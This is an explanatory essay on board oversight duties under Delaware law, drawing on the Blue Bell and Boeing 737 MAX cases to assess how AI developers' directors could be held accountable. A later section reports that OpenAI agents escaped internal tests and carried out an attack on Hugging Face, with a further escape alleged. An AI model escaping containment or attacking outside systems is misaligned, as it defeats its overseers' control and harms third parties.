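According to Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*, a lower court had dismissed the suit because it thought the shareholder was really complaining that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, not that it had none. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal because whatever controls Blue Bell had did not extend to its board. No board committee dealt with food safety, the directors had no set time to discuss it, and no rule required managers to report on it to the board. Managers had received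 alarming reports before the deaths, but the board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors.

Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had complied with food safety regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's answer that nominal compliance "does not imply that the board implemented a system to monitor food safety". The law firm did not think the ruling fundamentally changed the duty, but the ruling made clear that a board has to try to monitor whatever is "mission critical", or essential to the company's business. Blue Bell was privately held, so OpenAI's directors cannot escape the duty by arguing that the company has not yet listed its shares.

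### What Boeing's board knew about the 737 MAX

Shareholders accused Boeing's directors of similar mistakes after two of the company's new 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Morgan Zurn, a judge at the Court of Chancery, ruled in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) that the shareholders could sue the directors for poor oversight. Zurn took their allegations as true, as courts do at this early stage, and the case never reached a trial that could have tested them.

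In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The directors had approved the 737 MAX in August 2011. According to three people at the meeting, no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an older design would affect safety.

Until April 2019 Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. Its audit committee dealt mostly with financial risks and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX. Engineers could take concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but it had no way to pass them to the directors. In summer 2018 a senior manager at the 737 MAX factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. His warning and others like it never reached the board.

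The first crash was on October 29, 2018. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to the directors about it a week later, in a half-page email. He said the fleet was safe and did not mention the MCAS software. On November 12 the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. The next day Muilenburg told the board that the article was "categorically false". By then the US aviation regulator had estimated that, without a fix, MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two or three years. Boeing reached a similar conclusion, but management did not brief the directors on the danger.

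The board held its first call about the crash on November 23. Attendance was optional and there are no minutes. In its notes for the call, management explained MCAS and a planned software update, but described the update as a further improvement to a safe plane. In December the directors spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019, two weeks before the second plane crashed, they decided to put off any investigation of their own, possibly until regulators had finished theirs.

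Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, by alleging that the board had no real system for monitoring airplane safety and that it ignored the first crash. She found evidence of bad faith in the directors' own words. After the second crash, a director named Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality and safety. He recalled that he and David Calhoun, Boeing's lead director, had served on another company's board that began every meeting with the subject. Calhoun told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Both claims were false, and Zurn concluded that Calhoun, at least, knew what the board should have been doing.

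Zurn rejected a separate claim about Muilenburg's departure. The board had voted to dismiss him but called it a retirement, which let him keep share awards worth about $38.6 million. She thought the directors could reasonably have wanted to spare Boeing further public criticism.

Two months after the ruling, the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million. Insurers, not the directors, paid this money to Boeing, as FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reports. Up to $29.7 million of it was for the shareholders' lawyers, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing, according to Carrier Management (2021). One of those law firms lists Boeing's other obligations in Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*:

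- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and have at least three directors with knowledge of these fields
- write into the bylaws that the chief executive cannot also chair the board
- require the chief safety officer and the chief compliance officer to report to the board's safety committee
- run a programme for five years through which employees can raise safety concerns with an ombudsperson
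- tell the public about its safety improvements.

Boeing estimated in 2020 that the crisis had cost it at least $22.5 billion, and the payment was about 1% of that. The new reporting lines probably mattered more to future directors than the money did, but they did not guarantee safety. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft.

### Why bad faith is hard to prove

A director who reads a safety report carelessly may be negligent without acting in bad faith. To prove bad faith, shareholders need evidence that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Boeing's directors provided such evidence in emails and interviews, but most boards are more careful about what they write and say.

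Shareholders usually look for such evidence before they sue, using a legal right to inspect company records. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) treats the case as proof of this right's importance. Boeing handed over more than 44,000 documents, and Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if it was not among them. But in 2025 Delaware limited these inspections mostly to formal records, such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders might now have to start a case without emails like Collins's.

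Directors are even harder to hold liable when hackers cause the damage. In 2020 SolarWinds, a software company, unknowingly sent customers an update that contained hackers' code. Shareholders alleged that its full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but the Court of Chancery dismissed their suit in 2022. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company but saw no bad faith, partly because the board had assigned it to committees and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law. An AI developer whose safety committee rarely reported to the full board might have a similar defence.

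### Whether the duty covers AI safety

Model safety is probably mission critical at OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI. Blue Bell similarly depended on ice cream, and commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of Boeing's revenue in 2017. The case is weaker at Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, so a court might see AI safety as one business risk among many. SpaceX is a Texas company, so Delaware's judgments do not bind its directors.

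Claims against directors are easier to bring when the company has broken the law. Zurn noted that airplane safety, like food safety, was subject to outside regulation. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given large developers legal duties on catastrophic risk. A board that never checked whether management followed the company's published safety framework would find it harder to blame a failure on bad luck.

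Zurn said her list of failings was not a checklist, because boards have wide discretion over how they monitor risks. The list still gives AI developers a fair idea of what a court would look for.

| What a court would look for | Boeing's board before April 2019 | What an AI developer's board could do |
|---|---|---|
| A committee responsible for safety | None | Give a safety committee authority over training and internal use as well as releases |
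| Regular time to discuss safety | None | Discuss it every quarter and before each major release |
| Reports that management must provide | Only what the chief executive chose to send | List reportable incidents and set deadlines |
| A way for bad news to reach directors | Employees' complaints stopped at management | Meet the head of safety privately and read employees' reports |
| Minutes that record the discussion | Little or nothing about airplane safety | Record questions, answers and promised repairs |

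A board that did all this would probably satisfy a court even if the system worked badly, because the law requires only that directors try. That standard is much lower than what the public needs from directors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. Such a law would prevent the most obvious failure, which is having no committee, but it could not make directors attend. Boeing's first safety committee held 18 fact-finding sessions, and only one director attended more than half of them.

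A director who did not understand the technology, but asked sensible questions and believed a plausible answer, would probably be excused. Directors do not have to know everything, and they may rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. Zurn faulted Boeing's directors for two mistakes they could have avoided without knowing any engineering: they had no regular way to hear about airplane safety, and they accepted Muilenburg's assurances after a newspaper had reported a specific problem. She did not fault them for failing to understand flight software.

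Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received, but they may still have breached the duty if it never reached them because they had set up no way to hear about such warnings.

No public evidence indicates that OpenAI's directors knew before the attack on Hugging Face that agents were escaping, so a claim that they ignored warning signs would be weak. Shareholders would have to argue that the board had no oversight system that covered internal tests, and OpenAI would point to its Safety and Security Committee. That committee belongs to the nonprofit, so a court might also ask what it reported to the company's own board.

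By about July 20 OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Like Boeing's board after the first crash, directors who learned this had good reason to ask what had gone wrong and whether it could happen again. The pause in August would help their defence, especially if the minutes show that they discussed it. If they then accepted management's assurances without checking them, the escape alleged on September 20 would weaken that defence.

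### Who can take directors to court

An oversight suit recovers only the company's losses. Zurn called the dead and their families the primary victims of the crashes, but the claim before her was for Boeing's losses. If an AI model helped someone cause a disaster and the developer lost little money, its shareholders would have little to claim. Such suits also usually come after a disaster, so they protect the public mainly by making directors more careful beforehand.

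The board can sue a chief executive who conceals a safety problem. Vice Chancellor Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not explained why the board couldn't pursue those claims itself. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight.

#### Shareholders of public benefit corporations

At OpenAI and Anthropic, shareholders can also sue directors over how they balance profit with other interests if, alone or together, they hold 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company. As the law is worded, this threshold does not seem to apply to an ordinary oversight suit.

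At Anthropic's listing price of $83, $2 million would have bought about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily afford. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%, worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in KTVU's *Live updates* on Musk's trial. The Foundation and Microsoft qualify easily, but few others could. Microsoft profits from OpenAI's growth, and most of the Foundation's directors would be suing themselves if the two boards still overlap as they did in 2025. If OpenAI listed its shares, many more investors could sue.

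Even shareholders who qualify would struggle against informed directors with no conflict of interest, judging by the July 2026 ruling on MPower Financing.

#### Attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and members of the public generally cannot sue its directors for neglecting the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities on the public's behalf. They can investigate the Foundation, go to court to protect its assets, and enforce the safety terms they negotiated in 2025. Unlike shareholders, they can act before the company has lost money. But they are elected officials with many other responsibilities, and they would need outside experts to assess a disputed safety test.

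California is suing OpenAI's operating company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack, so a judgment would not by itself make any director personally liable. But the state could use the case to obtain board minutes and emails that outsiders have never seen, and these might show whether the directors knew about the earlier escapes.

### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman only because he had sued too late. KTVU reports that a nine-member advisory jury reached this verdict in less than two hours on May 18, 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as her own and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

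Musk had sued as a co-founder and donor. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by using his donations for a purpose he hadn't intended, and had unjustly enriched themselves. The law allowed two to three years to bring such claims. OpenAI argued that he had known about and supported its plans for a for-profit business, but sued only once OpenAI had become a strong competitor to xAI.

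The verdict therefore did not settle any question of safety oversight, including whether OpenAI's directors had supervised Altman properly or whether he had misled them, as former directors testified. It also neither confirmed nor contradicted the testimony of Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

### Directors who answer to nobody

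Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think directors shielded from investors are themselves a danger. They call these directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because they decide how much profit to give up for a social purpose and investors cannot overrule them. Governance Intelligence summarises their argument in *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026).

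Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Several US state pension funds sold their investments in Unilever, which by Fried and Reiter's account lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then transferred the rights to sell the ice cream there, so sales continued and the board had harmed investors without achieving its aim.

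Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors put investors' money at risk by dismissing Altman, and several prominent safety researchers left after he returned. They find Anthropic's structure less risky for investors, because a large enough majority of investors can reportedly remove the directors who protect its mission. But they concede that this "kill switch" may make those directors less effective at protecting safety.

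That concession is also the main reply to their argument. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than investors, so directors who answered only to investors might approve releases that a board considering harm to the public would refuse.

Two cases are also thin evidence that insulated boards tend to overreach. Ben & Jerry's board took a position in a political conflict, where people disagree about what a social mission requires. A safety question, such as whether an AI agent can escape from a test, is more factual. OpenAI's directors failed in 2023 partly because they were badly prepared. The safety researchers left after investors and employees had prevailed over the board, so their departures could equally have resulted from directors being too weak.

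Fried and Reiter's point about accountability is stronger. The Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so those who overreach or never act do not have to face an election. Giving investors control is one remedy. The California Attorney General could also, for example, use the regular meetings under the 2025 agreement to ask why OpenAI's safety committee approved or delayed particular releases.
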